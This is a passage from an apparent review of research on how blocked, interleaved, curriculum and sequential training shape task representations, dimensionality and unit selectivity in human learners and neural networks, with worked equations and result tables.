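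This geometry matches that of rich networks, but the match does not show that blocked training produced the geometry. The analyses pool the participants into one group, so they include no comparison with people who trained on interleaved trials. The networks also developed the same geometry after training on interleaved trials. In both people and networks, perpendicular directions do not show whether individual neurons are task-selective.

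### Switching before the network has mastered a task

Mayo, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Via Interleaving*, studied schedules between the two extremes. They divided the ten classes of a standard image dataset into two five-way classification tasks and trained a deep network on them alternately. Each task had its own output layer, and the cue selected which one to use.

The researchers varied the length of a run from a single batch, which is close to random mixing, to all 90 passes through one task's images, which gives one switch. Each pass contained 48 batches of 512 images. Every schedule had the same total amount of training, so a schedule with 15-pass runs, for example, had 12 runs and 11 switches.

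Longer runs on one task caused more forgetting of the other. But after switching back to a task, the network recovered its earlier accuracy much faster than it had first reached it, and recovery became faster with practice. Some knowledge of a task therefore remained in the weights even after the network's accuracy on that task had dropped.

With further training in alternating runs of 15 passes, the network eventually learned both tasks and generalised well to new images, though this took more than twice the training needed to learn either task alone. Switching tasks only once caused the usual catastrophic forgetting. The network could therefore learn both tasks without training on them within the same few trials, as long as training kept returning to each one.

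Mayo and colleagues suggest that when tasks alternate, updates to a weight accumulate if both tasks push it in the same direction or if only one task affects it. If the tasks push it in opposite directions, the updates cancel and the weight contributes little to either task. This could separate the tasks without any added mechanism to protect weights, but it does not imply task-selective units, because one unit can have some weights that help task A and others that help task B.

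The tasks were also easier to combine than the blob tasks. No image belonged to both tasks, and each task had its own output layer, so the network never had to produce two different answers for the same image. Alternation might work less well when tasks conflict and share an output.

### How fast gates turn long blocks into an advantage

Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, built a network that becomes more specialised with longer blocks. It has two paths, each consisting of a set of weights W and a gate c:

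y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

The network receives no task cue, so it has to detect a switch from its errors. Gradient descent trains both the weights and the gates, but the gates change faster. A penalty discourages negative gates and keeps the total size of all the gates near 1.

To see how the gates protect old knowledge, describe each path by two numbers, which measure how well its weights reproduce the solutions to tasks A and B. Suppose path 1 is (1, 0), path 2 is (0, 1), and only gate 1 is open. The output is then (1, 0), which is correct for task A. When task B begins, the correct output becomes (0, 1), so the error is (−1, 1). The push on each gate is the product of its path and the error:

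gate 1: (1, 0) · (−1, 1) = −1
gate 2: (0, 1) · (−1, 1) = +1

Gate 1 closes and gate 2 opens. The error also pushes path 1's weights towards task B, but the weights change about 43 times more slowly than the gates, because their time constant in the main simulation is 1.3 and the gates' is 0.03. Gate 1 therefore closes before the weights can change much, and their updates then almost stop.

If both paths are (1, 0) and both gates are at 0.5, the error pushes both gates down equally. Neither path contains a solution to task B, so the network has to overwrite its weights. Sandbrink and colleagues call this regime "forgetful" and the regime with specialised paths "flexible".

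The researchers also calculated how much specialisation a flexible network loses during a switch. Let w̄ measure how specialised the paths are, from 0 to 1, and let c̄ be the difference between the gates. Starting from fully specialised paths,

w̄² = 1 − ½ (τ_c/τ_w)(1 − c̄²)

where τ_c and τ_w are the time constants of the gates and weights. Specialisation is lowest when the gates are equal, halfway through the switch. With the values above, it falls only to 0.994. If the gates were as slow as the weights, it would fall to 0.707.

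Early in training, both paths relearned the current task in every block. They divided the tasks between them only after several switches. The division then reinforced itself, because more specialised paths make the gates switch faster, and faster gates protect that specialisation. A comparison network without the speed difference or the constraints on the gates never developed this division.

Sandbrink and colleagues then varied the length of the blocks while keeping total training time constant. Longer blocks produced more specialised paths, even though they meant fewer switches. A longer block gives the feedback between gates and weights more time to work, although it might also be expected to undo more of the previous block's learning. Blocks can probably be too long, since the paths needed several switches to divide the tasks.

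The effect also appeared when the two paths were not built in. In an ordinary two-layer linear network whose second layer was constrained and learned faster than the first, the first-layer units formed two groups, each aligned with one task, and the second layer selected between them.

FTV would not detect this specialisation. The first-layer units receive the same inputs in both tasks, with no task cue, so once their weights settle, they respond the same way in both tasks. Their FTVs would be close to zero, even though the output depends on each group mainly for one task. Silencing a group should show which task depends on it.

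The gated network does not fully explain the human results. It can identify the current task only after a few errors following each switch, whereas the people in the tree experiment saw the garden, which indicated the task, and received no feedback at test. A fair comparison would give the network a cue and test it on random trials with learning switched off.

### Similar tasks can reverse the advantage

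*A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects* (2017) used a recurrent network to model how people learn movement sequences, and varied the overlap between sequences and the number of training blocks before the sequence changed. The two factors interacted, sometimes producing interference and sometimes helping learning.

*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (Menghi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) examined task similarity under interleaved training alone. Fifty-four people predicted whether each of two seeds would grow. One seed's growth depended on the amounts of water and light, and the other's depended on its position on a map. Both kinds of information were always on the screen, and participants could tell from the seed which one mattered. For half the participants, the two tasks had the same underlying structure, so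 the boundary between high and low water relative to light matched the one on the map. For the other half, the boundaries were perpendicular.

The shared structure made learning harder, although the researchers had expected it to help. Accuracy during training was 60.4 per cent with the same structure and 66.6 per cent with different structures, a difference of 0.80 standard deviations. At test, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

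Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields suggest why. When the two tasks had the same structure, corresponding stimuli initially produced similar activity. With practice, they came to produce less similar activity than other pairs. In a related result, a neural network needed more training to make its representations of the two tasks perpendicular when the tasks had the same structure. Similar tasks may therefore be harder to interleave because the learner first has to separate representations that start out alike.

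*Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, by Menghi, Vigano' and colleagues, compared interleaved with blocked training. When the structures were similar, interleaving again hurt performance, but blocked training improved it and helped people transfer what they had learned. This benefit appeared only when people learned the water-and-light task before the map task. A neural network model reproduced the results.

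Learning similar tasks in blocks can still cause interference, as it did when Holton and colleagues changed the rule by 30 degrees.

The way a task presents its cue may also matter. For *The influence of blocked versus interleaved training regimes and sleep*, Habibi, Senoussi and colleagues (2025) taught people to classify insects in three tasks. In the first experiment (89 people), the cue appeared before the insect. The blocked group was more accurate during training (80 per cent against 67), but the groups were almost equal on the interleaved test (75 and 73 per cent). In the second experiment (103 people), the insect appeared first and the cues were meaningful labels, such as "Urban" and "Rural". This time, the blocked group kept its advantage at test and a day later. Both the order and the labels changed between experiments, so it is unclear which mattered.

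Habibi and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to imitate each person's test answers and measured the distance between its hidden activity in different tasks. The distances did not differ between schedules in either experiment, even when blocked training had improved accuracy. But these networks learned from people's test answers, not from the blocked or interleaved training trials. They show one way a network might produce those answers, but another network could produce the same answers with very different units.

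## Does teaching simple cases before hard ones leave a different representation?

Teaching simple cases first can leave a network with a different representation, but how it changes depends on what the hard cases require. The network's activity has to spread into new directions if the hard cases require information that the simple cases let it ignore, but it can keep using the few directions it found first if they require the same information at finer precision. Most of the evidence is about populations of units, so it doesn't show whether individual units become more selective.

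### A rule with two exceptions

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, had people and networks sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. Each bug has three features with two possible values each, which makes eight bugs. For six of them, one feature (the rule feature) determines the label. The other two are exceptions. They have the same values on the remaining two features, and each has the opposite label from the one the rule predicts. A learner therefore needs all three features to classify every bug correctly.

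Training consisted of five blocks of 48 trials, in one of three orders. Each order contained 180 rule trials and 60 exception trials, so the orders differed only in when the exceptions appeared. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of people and networks that followed the rule and its exceptions at test.

| Order | Exceptions in blocks 1 to 5 | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
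| Simple to complex | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| No curriculum | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Complex to simple | 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Rubruck and colleagues trained one network for each of the 207 participants, using that person's exact sequence of trials. The networks had 32 hidden ReLU units and small initial weights, which put them in the rich regime. The researchers added noise to the hidden activity and chose the noise level and learning rate that best matched people's learning curves, so part of the resemblance between networks and people comes from this fitting. But the simple-to-complex order improved accuracy on exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations of noise and learning rate they tried.

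Without a curriculum, both people and networks tended to learn the rule first. Every network's accuracy on exceptions fell below chance early in training because it applied the rule to bugs that break it. At test, networks trained from simple to complex were 7.1 percentage points more accurate on exceptions than those without a curriculum, but 2.4 points less accurate on the other bugs. The simple-to-complex order improved people's accuracy on both kinds of bug.

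One reason this order may help is the mixture of trials. When a quarter of the trials are exceptions, a network that follows the rule alone scores 75 per cent. In the final block of the simple-to-complex order, half the trials are exceptions, so the same network scores 50 per cent, no better than guessing. By then the network has already learned the rule, and its remaining errors train it to use the other two features.

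### What changed in the hidden layer

At the end of training, the participation ratio of the eight hidden patterns was 2.37 with the simple-to-complex order and 2.27 without a curriculum. The difference is reliable but small (less than 5 per cent). For comparison, the eight inputs have a participation ratio of exactly 3, because they vary equally in three independent directions.

Rubruck and colleagues measured the change along two perpendicular axes. The rule axis runs between the average activity patterns for good and bad bugs among the six that follow the rule, and the exception axis separates the two exceptions. The simple-to-complex order increased the separation along the exception axis by 1.58 units of activity, but the two groups of networks did not differ significantly along the rule axis.

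A small change in the participation ratio can hide a larger change in variance along one direction. If the variances along three directions are 4, 1.75 and 1, the participation ratio is 2.27. Raising the middle variance by about a quarter, to 2.2, increases the ratio only to 2.37.

Across all 207 networks, the final participation ratio correlated at 0.70 with accuracy on exceptions. This figure pools networks from all three training orders, which differed in both measures. In a second experiment, the correlations within each training condition ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. The correlation also doesn't show whether the higher participation ratio or the better accuracy came first. A network has to separate the exceptions from the other bugs to classify them correctly, so learning the exceptions could itself raise the participation ratio, whatever the training order.

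Neither the participation ratio nor the separation along the exception axis shows whether the curriculum made units more selective, since rotating the activity leaves both unchanged.

### How much of the benefit is recency?

Training from simple to complex ends with many exceptions, while training in the reverse order ends with a block that has none. Differences at test could therefore reflect the influence of the latest examples and might disappear with a little more training.

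To check this, Rubruck and colleagues retrained every network with an extra final block, which had 36 rule trials and 12 exceptions in all three conditions. The simple-to-complex order still improved accuracy on exceptions by 4.0 percentage points, compared with 6.3 points in matching simulations without the extra block, so about a third of the benefit was due to recency. With the extra block, the simple-to-complex order no longer lowered accuracy on rule-following bugs, and the complex-to-simple order's large deficit on exceptions disappeared.

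The extra block equalises only the last 48 trials, so it might not remove all the influence of earlier blocks. But it eliminated the complex-to-simple deficit, which suggests it was long enough to remove most of the recency effect. The researchers did not report participation ratios after the extra block, so it is unclear how much of the small difference in dimensionality would remain.

Recency also complicates comparisons between blocked and interleaved training, because a blocked network always finishes training on a single task. Results after a final mixed block would be harder to interpret in this case, because the block would reteach the forgotten task. Researchers could instead measure how quickly the network relearns the forgotten task.

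### Starting from a compressed representation

Rubruck and colleagues argue that learning a simple rule compresses the representation, removing variation in features that the rule doesn't need. Once a feature has almost no effect on hidden activity, the gradients that could restore it are weak. On this account, a simple-to-complex order helps the network undo the compression, so it should help most when the network starts out compressed.

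To test this prediction, the researchers first trained new networks on a different task. Half learned a rule based on one feature, and half learned an "exclusive or" (XOR) rule, in which the answer depends on whether two features match. The networks then kept their weights and learned the main task, the bugs with exceptions, with or without the curriculum.

After pretraining, the participation ratio was 1.09 for the one-feature rule and 2.93 for XOR. The one-feature networks had therefore collapsed their representation almost to a line. The XOR networks' higher ratio does not show that they kept all three features, because the ratio measures how many directions the activity varies along, not how many input features it represents. For example, suppose the hidden layer contains four equally active groups of units, and each group responds to one combination of the two relevant features. The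 eight bugs then produce only four distinct patterns, all equally far apart, and the participation ratio is 3 even though the third feature has no effect on any unit.

As predicted, the curriculum helped more after one-feature pretraining. In the table, "benefit" means the percentage-point improvement in test accuracy on exceptions compared with no curriculum.

| Measure | One-feature pretraining | XOR pretraining |
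|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio after pretraining | 1.09 | 2.93 |
| Benefit of the curriculum | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Curriculum's effect on final participation ratio | +0.06 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Benefit with the hidden layer frozen | 11.1 | 11.3 |

In the control shown in the last row, the researchers froze the hidden layer at its random initial weights and trained only the output weights. Pretraining could no longer compress the representation, and the participation ratio stayed at 3.36 in both groups. The type of pretraining then made no difference to the curriculum's benefit. This supports the claim that pretraining affects the benefit by changing the hidden layer, and that its changes to the output weights alone are not enough.

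The theory also cannot explain all of the curriculum's benefit. The frozen networks benefited more than ordinary networks did, even though their hidden representation could not change, so a curriculum can help without undoing any compression. Some of their benefit may come from recency, because only the first experiment included the extra balanced block. The frozen networks also started with weights 100 times larger, which kept the noise from drowning out their activity. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that compression increases how much a rich network gains from the curriculum.

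People showed a similar pattern in an experiment with 1,027 participants. The curriculum raised the share who followed the rule and its exceptions in the final training block from 41.7 to 78.8 per cent after one-feature pretraining, and from 51.4 to 73.4 per cent after XOR pretraining. The researchers estimated attention from how much people slowed down when a feature changed between trials, but did not record brain activity. Among people who learned the one-feature rule, those who had come to attend most selectively to the relevant feature gained more from the curriculum.

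### When an easy start leaves fewer dimensions

An easy start can also have the opposite effect on dimensionality. In *Easing into learning*, Volk, Pack and Bakhtiari (2024) trained a convolutional network to judge which way a striped pattern was rotated from a reference angle. Smaller rotations are harder to judge. One version began with large rotations and moved on to smaller ones, while another trained only on the smallest, 0.5 degrees.

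The researchers then tested both versions on patterns with stripes twice as fine. They measured generalisation with a specificity index, a normalised difference between test and training losses, where lower values mean better generalisation. The index was 0.31 after easy-to-hard training and 0.47 after training on hard examples alone.

In this network, every layer connected directly to the output unit, and training changed these connections much more than the ones between layers. Training therefore mainly changed which existing features the output used. Volk and colleagues recorded how the 100 units with the largest output weights responded to 100 natural images. They concluded that easy-to-hard training led the output to rely on a lower-dimensional set of directions, or readout subspace.

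Part of their evidence is that the ten largest singular values of the activity, which measure how much it varies along its main directions, were larger after easy-to-hard training. This alone is ambiguous, because doubling all the activity would double every singular value without changing the dimensionality. The evidence is clearer in networks trained at a single difficulty, where the activity of the important units varied more along one main direction the easier the task was.

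Volk and colleagues also trained a network on the hard task alone, but changed the output weights of only the 100 units that had mattered most in a network trained on an easy task. Its specificity index was 0.32, almost as good as after the full curriculum. Restricting training to any 100 units might also help, because fewer weights would need adjusting, so a comparison with randomly chosen units would be useful.

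A later conference abstract, *How sequential curricula enhance visual learning generalization* (Volk, 2025), describes harder tasks as "piggybacking" on the subspace that the easy task established. Networks trained on easy and hard examples in random order developed an implicit curriculum, but they needed more examples than networks with an explicit one. *The curriculum effect in visual learning* reports that easy-to-hard training also improved generalisation in people.

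These results are compatible with those of Rubruck and colleagues because the two studies used different hard cases. A small rotation requires the same kind of judgement as a large one, so directions that work for the easy task remain useful for the hard one. The exceptions require two features that the rule ignores, so the network has to add a direction. The measurements also differ. Rubruck and colleagues measured how a hidden layer represents the task's stimuli, while Volk and colleagues measured how the units most important to the output respond to unrelated images.

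### Choosing the right simple cases

The simple cases must also include the structure that the full task needs. Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025), in *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, studied this in recurrent networks of 128 tanh units and in mice. Each trial presents the same odour twice, each time for two or five seconds. The mouse or network should respond after the second odour if the durations differ (short-long or long-short) and hold back if both are short.

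The networks trained for 1,000 blocks of four trials. For some, the first 300 blocks contained only short-long and long-short trials, a simpler version of the task in which every trial requires a response. These networks later performed the full task without errors. Networks that trained on the full task throughout often responded too early on long-short trials.

Networks trained first on the simpler version had a lower-dimensional representation, with more of the variance in the first three principal components. They also used a shared code for time across trial types. A decoder trained to read elapsed time from one type of trial worked much better on the other types in these networks than in networks without the easy start. Activity between odours followed a repeating loop that was already present before the full task began. Learning to withhold a response on short-short trials then required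 only a small adjustment.

Starting with short-long trials alone gave no significant improvement. The networks learned to respond after any long odour, a strategy that fails on long-short trials and was hard to correct. Starting with long-short trials alone worked for only some networks. A simple task is therefore not necessarily a good starting point just because it is part of the full task.

Mice that began with short-long trials also got stuck responding after any long odour. This strategy gets 75 per cent of trials right on the full task, because it works on short-short trials, which make up half the total, and short-long trials, which make up a quarter. Activity in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in memory and timing, was higher-dimensional in these mice than in mice that started with both trial types, and their code for time transferred less well between trial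 types. The comparison of dimensionality pooled neurons from several animals and divided the data into four splits, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison between individual animals.

### Slow units or recurrent connections

Two curricula that both run from easy to hard can produce different mechanisms. In *Emergent mechanisms for long timescales depend on training curriculum*, Khajehabdollahi, Zeraati and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks of 500 units to read a stream of zeros and ones. In the parity task, the network must report at each step whether the last N digits contain an odd number of ones, so a larger N requires a longer memory.

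A unit's own memory depends on its time constant τ, which training could adjust. Leaving aside the activation function, a unit's activity at each step is

new activity = (1 − 1/τ) × old activity + (1/τ) × input

The unit keeps none of its old activity when τ is 1, and 80 per cent per step when τ is 5, which leaves about 11 per cent after ten steps. A network can also retain information by passing activity between units through its recurrent connections, even if every τ is 1.

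Both curricula started at N = 2 and increased N by one each time the network reached 98 per cent accuracy. In the replacing curriculum, the network trained only on the current N. In the cumulative curriculum, it also kept training on every earlier N, with a separate output for each.

| Result on the parity task | Replacing curriculum | Cumulative curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Largest N that networks reliably reached | About 35 | At least 100 |
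| Average τ as N increased | Rose | Fell towards 1 |
| More damaging to silence (at N = 30) | The 20 slowest units | The 20 fastest units |
| Performance on earlier Ns | Forgotten | Retained |

Networks trained with the replacing curriculum thus relied on slow units, while those trained with the cumulative curriculum held memories through recurrent connections. Fixing every τ at 1 made the replacing networks much worse but did not impair the cumulative networks, which also tolerated random changes to their weights better. The dimensionality of the activity rose almost in proportion to N under both curricula, so measuring dimensionality alone would not reveal the difference in mechanism.

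This experiment does not isolate the effect of an easy start. Both curricula introduce the values of N in the same order, but a cumulative network must perform every task up to the current N, while a replacing network must perform only the latest one. The need to hold several memories at once could explain the difference in time constants. Networks trained on many values of N together from the start also learned the small ones first, much as the visual networks developed their own curriculum. Comparing time constants between these networks and cumulative ones that had reached the same N would help separate the effect of the imposed order from that of the task demands.

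In *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in networks trained with the cumulative curriculum, where the time constants fell towards 1 while the units' activity became slower. They also built networks by adding a small module for each new N and freezing the earlier modules, so each module specialised in one N by design. These networks solved larger Ns than ordinary networks with a similar number of trainable parameters. Each new module received input from the one before it, so the network could reuse earlier computations even though its units were specialised.

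### Pretraining on component tasks

A curriculum can also begin with separate tasks that later combine into a harder one. Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2024), in *Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals*, pretrained recurrent networks on simple "kindergarten" tasks before training them on a complex decision task previously given to rats. Only networks trained on the kindergarten tasks adopted strategies like the rats'. These networks also had richer dynamics than networks trained in other ways, and these dynamics emerged during pretraining.

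*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* describes a similar approach, pretraining networks on the basic elements of a task. Pretrained networks corresponded more closely to human data. In both cases, pretraining changes what the network practises as well as the order of training. A strict test of order would train a second group of networks on the same component tasks, mixed with the complex task from the start.

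In their study of economic choice, Battista and colleagues pretrained networks on the standard task, or on the standard task and then the risky one, before training them on a more complex target task. Each stage of pretraining reduced the number of trials the networks needed to learn the target task, but faster learning does not show whether they used the same units for the earlier tasks and the target task.

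In one experiment in Dekker (2021), *Training curricula and structured representations in human and machine learning*, people benefited from learning individual rules one at a time before combining them, but standard neural networks did not.

### Does the difference last?

Some effects of an easy start disappear with enough training. In *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 networks for each of several training orders. The networks had four hidden units and learned an XOR task in which noisier inputs made the task harder. After initial training, 11.46 per cent of the networks trained with gradually increasing noise scored above 65 per cent on a hard test, compared with 1.07 per cent of those trained with noise levels in random order and none of those trained on hard examples alone.

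The researchers then continued training every network on hard examples, for up to 1,000 times as long as the initial training. Networks that had started with random or hard examples eventually caught up. The initial order affected how quickly these networks learned the task, but not their final accuracy.

A badly chosen order had a more lasting effect. Strittmatter and colleagues designed another schedule that concentrated on some combinations of features at first and gradually shifted to the others. Almost all these networks did well on their final training trials, but none scored above 65 per cent on the full test, and even after the longest additional training they remained at chance. The researchers suggest that the networks got stuck on a solution to only part of the task. The same schedule also impaired learning in an experiment with 200 people.

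These comparisons measure accuracy, but equally accurate networks can still represent a task differently, as Turner and Barak found with shared and separate attractors. Network size may also matter, since *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) reports that the effect of a curriculum vanishes when a network has enough surplus parameters. Rubruck and colleagues used 32 hidden units throughout, so their small difference in dimensionality might not appear in a wider network.

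## Why would joint and sequential training select different features?

A network can usually fit the same training examples in many ways, and the training procedure determines which solution it reaches. In simplified networks, joint and sequential training amount to minimising different penalties on the features used. Both favour features that the two tasks can share, but sequential training can also make the later task rely on only a few of the features learned for the earlier one. This theory mainly concerns which features the outputs use, so it is less informative about the selectivity of individual units.

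### The cost of joint training

*Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) compares training on two tasks at once with training on one and then the other. Part of its theory concerns diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own hidden unit. The unit multiplies the feature by a weight w, and the output multiplies the result by a second weight v, so the feature's overall weight is wv. These networks have no activation function and receive no task cue. In joint training, each task has its own output, computed from the same hidden units.

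Call a feature's overall weight a in the first task and b in the second. The two output weights must then be a/w and b/w. Lippl and Lindsey assume that, among all the solutions that fit both tasks' training data perfectly, training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. For one feature, that sum is

w² + (a² + b²)/w²

It is smallest when w² = √(a² + b²), where it equals 2√(a² + b²). Adding up all the features gives

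joint cost = 2 Σ √(a² + b²)

Statisticians call a penalty of this form the group lasso. Suppose one shared feature has a weight of 3 in the first task and 4 in the second. Its penalty is 2 × √(3² + 4²) = 10. If two separate features each carried one of these weights and were used in only one task, the total penalty would be 2 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 14. Joint training therefore favours sharing when one feature can serve both tasks.

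The same cost applies to ReLU networks, up to a constant factor, if a and b are a unit's output weights multiplied by the length of its input weight vector. For both kinds of network, the derivation assumes that training explicitly favors small weights. Gradient descent from tiny initial weights favors them in the same way in two-layer diagonal networks with one output. Lippl and Lindsey treat this equivalence as a reasonable approximation for networks with two outputs.

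### The cost of sequential training

For sequential training, the diagonal network starts with almost zero weights and learns the first task perfectly. The researchers then reset the output weights to a fixed size γ and adjust the network so that its output starts at zero. Finally, the network learns the second task perfectly, using gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error. Under these conditions, it reaches the solution that minimises

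sequential cost = Σ (|a| + γ²) q(2b / (|a| + γ²))

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

where arcsinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1)). The first task is over, so each a is now fixed.

The table shows the cost of giving a feature a weight of 1 or 2 in the second task, with γ = 0. The joint columns show how much the joint cost increases if a stays fixed, which is a simplification because joint training adjusts a and b together.

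| Weight in first task (a) | Joint, b = 1 | Joint, b = 2 | Sequential, b = 1 | Sequential, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 3.98 | 8.62 | 19.99 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.47 | 0.93 | 3.30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Both schedules favor reusing features with large weights in the first task, but sequential training favors them more strongly. In sequential training, the penalty for using a feature that the first task barely used is about nine times the penalty for one with a first-task weight of 1, compared with about 2.4 times in joint training.

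The penalty also affects how many features the second task uses. For a feature that was strong in the first task, doubling the weight b quadruples the penalty. Two such features with a weight of 1 each add 0.02 in total, while one with a weight of 2 adds 0.04, so spreading the weight over many old features keeps the penalty lower. For a nearly unused feature, doubling b only roughly doubles the penalty. Spreading the weight then lowers the penalty little or not at all, and the network tends to learn only a few new features.

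Lippl and Lindsey tested these predictions on diagonal networks with 1,000 input features, of which 40 mattered in each task. When the tasks shared 20 or 30 relevant features, joint and sequential training both gave lower error on the second task than training on that task alone. Both also did better than a network that could change only its output weights after the first task, which suggests that the networks learned new features as well as reusing old ones.

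In this form of sequential training, unlike the blocked training described earlier, the researchers discard the first task's output weights and never test that task again. Their theory therefore predicts which old features the second task uses, but not whether those features still support the first task. FTV would not show whether they do either, because the network has no task cue.

### Nested feature selection

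With γ = 0, doubling both a and b doubles the penalty for using a feature. So if the penalty grows as b^p, it must scale with a as a^(1−p). For strong old features, the penalty is close to b²/a, so p is 2. For new features, it is roughly proportional to b, so p is close to 1. The penalty therefore can't encourage the smallest number of features (p = 1) and the strongest preference for old ones (p = 2) at the same time.

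Between these extremes, sequential training can lead the second task to use a sparse subset of the features learned for the first, which Lippl and Lindsey call nested feature selection. When a is near 0.1 and b is near 1, the sequential penalty grows as b to the power 1.43 and changes as a to the power −0.43, so it encourages a small set of features while still favouring old ones. The corresponding powers for joint training are 1.10 and −0.10, so a feature's role in the first task makes little difference.

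This led the researchers to try weight rescaling, which multiplies the network's weights by a constant between the two tasks. In a diagonal network, the hidden weight is the square root of |a| after the first task, so multiplying it by about 0.32 has the same effect as reducing a from 1 to 0.1. They tested this with a first task that used 40 features and a second that used some of the same ones. Without rescaling, networks needed about as many examples to learn the second task when it used few features as when it used many. With their weights scaled down, they needed fewer examples when the task used fewer features. Very small scaling factors weakened the preference for features from the first task.

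ReLU networks did not need rescaling. Their units can also change the direction of their input weights, which determines what they respond to. For these networks, Lippl and Lindsey assume that training on the second task minimises the total squared change in weights:

Σ ( ‖w − w₁‖² + (v − γ)² )

where, for each unit, w is its list of input weights, w₁ is that list after the first task, v is its output weight, and γ is the value to which v was reset. If a unit's direction changes even slightly, this cost favours sparser solutions. In experiments where the first task needed six features and the second needed some of them, sequentially trained networks learned faster when the second task needed fewer features, while jointly trained networks did not. But Lippl and Lindsey had seen this result before they derived the cost, so they describe it as a "postdiction" rather than a prediction.

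They also grouped the hidden units by the direction of their input weights, giving more influence to units that contributed more to the output. When the second task needed only one of the six features, the sequentially trained networks effectively used one group of similar units. Networks with weights scaled up tenfold did not narrow to one group. Jointly trained networks couldn't, because they still needed the other five features for the first task. The difference between joint and sequential training may therefore come from having to perform both tasks at the end rather than from the order of training. A fairer comparison would use a sequential network whose performance on the first task is protected.

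Training order can also matter when two tasks need similar but not identical features. A jointly trained ReLU network uses different units for the two features, while a sequentially trained one can adapt the unit it learned for the first task, which may leave it with a unit for the second feature and none for the first. When the features had a cosine similarity of 0.9, sequential training gave lower error than learning the second task alone, but joint training did so only when examples were scarce. When the features were identical and examples were scarce, joint training did better than sequential training.

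### Testing the theory in deeper networks

The features of a deep network are hard to list, so Lippl and Lindsey looked for two signs of nested feature selection at the population level. The participation ratio should fall during training on the second task, and nearly all the remaining dimensions should come from the representation learned for the first. They measured this overlap with the effective number of shared dimensions. For example, if one representation consists of ten uncorrelated units with equal variances and another consists of five of those units, the number is five.

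The researchers trained networks to classify 98 of the 100 classes in an image dataset and then to distinguish the other two. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, scaling the weights down between tasks improved accuracy and produced both signs. Without rescaling, the participation ratio did not fall. Halving the weights also helped convolutional networks pretrained on a larger image dataset.

A vision transformer showed both signs without rescaling, and scaling its weights up or down reduced accuracy. These results support the link between nested selection and good performance, but the theory does not predict which architectures need rescaling. Both signs are measured across the population of units, so they don't show whether individual units became more selective.

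*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption of tiny initial weights. It finds that when these weights are large, the first task does not affect which features the second task favours, and there is no preference for a small set of features. The two powers in the trade-off can therefore sum to anything from 1 to 2.

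Starting with smaller weights in the first layer than in the second weakened the preference for old features but encouraged sparser solutions. In diagonal networks that had learned the first task perfectly, this initialization increased error when the second task depended on all the old features and reduced error when it depended on only a tenth of them.

Anguita and colleagues found that ResNets also did better on the second task when their early layers started with smaller weights, although the benefit did not vary consistently with the scaling factor. The smaller weights produced the same two signs of nested selection in the final layer. The theory does not include the nonlinearity, shortcut connections or batch normalisation (which rescales activity during training) found in ResNets. The researchers also did not control how many features the tasks shared.

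Resetting the output before the second task is another assumption that often fails in practice. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, instead started the second task from the overall weights learned in the first. In the limit they study, where the two layers start almost balanced, the cost of a feature is:

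- zero if the feature is inherited and its weight keeps the same sign
- |b| if the feature is new
- 2|b| if the feature is inherited and its weight changes sign, which follows from their formula

The size of a feature's weight in the first task no longer matters. Since using inherited features with the right sign adds no penalty, the penalty alone does not favor a small subset of them. Nested feature selection may therefore depend on the reset.

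Inheriting the right features can reduce the number of examples a network needs. Suppose 40 of 1,000 features matter, and the network has inherited 30 of them with the correct signs and no irrelevant ones. Without noise, and ignoring constant factors, it needs about 40 + 10 ln(1000) ≈ 109 examples, compared with 40 ln(1000) ≈ 276 if it had to find all 40.

### How learning speed produces mixed units

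A second theory covers only joint training, but its claims about units are more direct. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks to list the properties of objects in three contexts. The inputs identified the object and the context. Some properties applied in every context, and others in only one.

To understand these networks, the researchers built simpler ones from linear pathways that switch on and off in particular contexts. They looked for a set of pathways that would reproduce the ReLU network's loss throughout training. The matching set had one pathway active in all three contexts and three pathways each active in two. The researchers conclude that the ReLU network had no units specific to a single context.

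The following example shows how such pathways can produce a context-specific answer. Suppose an object has a property only in context 1, so the output should be 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The common pathway learns the average, 1/3, and the others correct it:

| Pathway | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Off in context 1 | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Off in context 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
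| Off in context 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Total output | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers call this structured mixed selectivity. Each unit is active in several contexts, but in a regular pattern. If a unit is off in context 1 and varies equally in the other two, its FTV is −1 for contexts 1 and 2 but zero for contexts 2 and 3. An analyst who compared only one pair could therefore call the unit either task-selective or mixed, depending on the pair.

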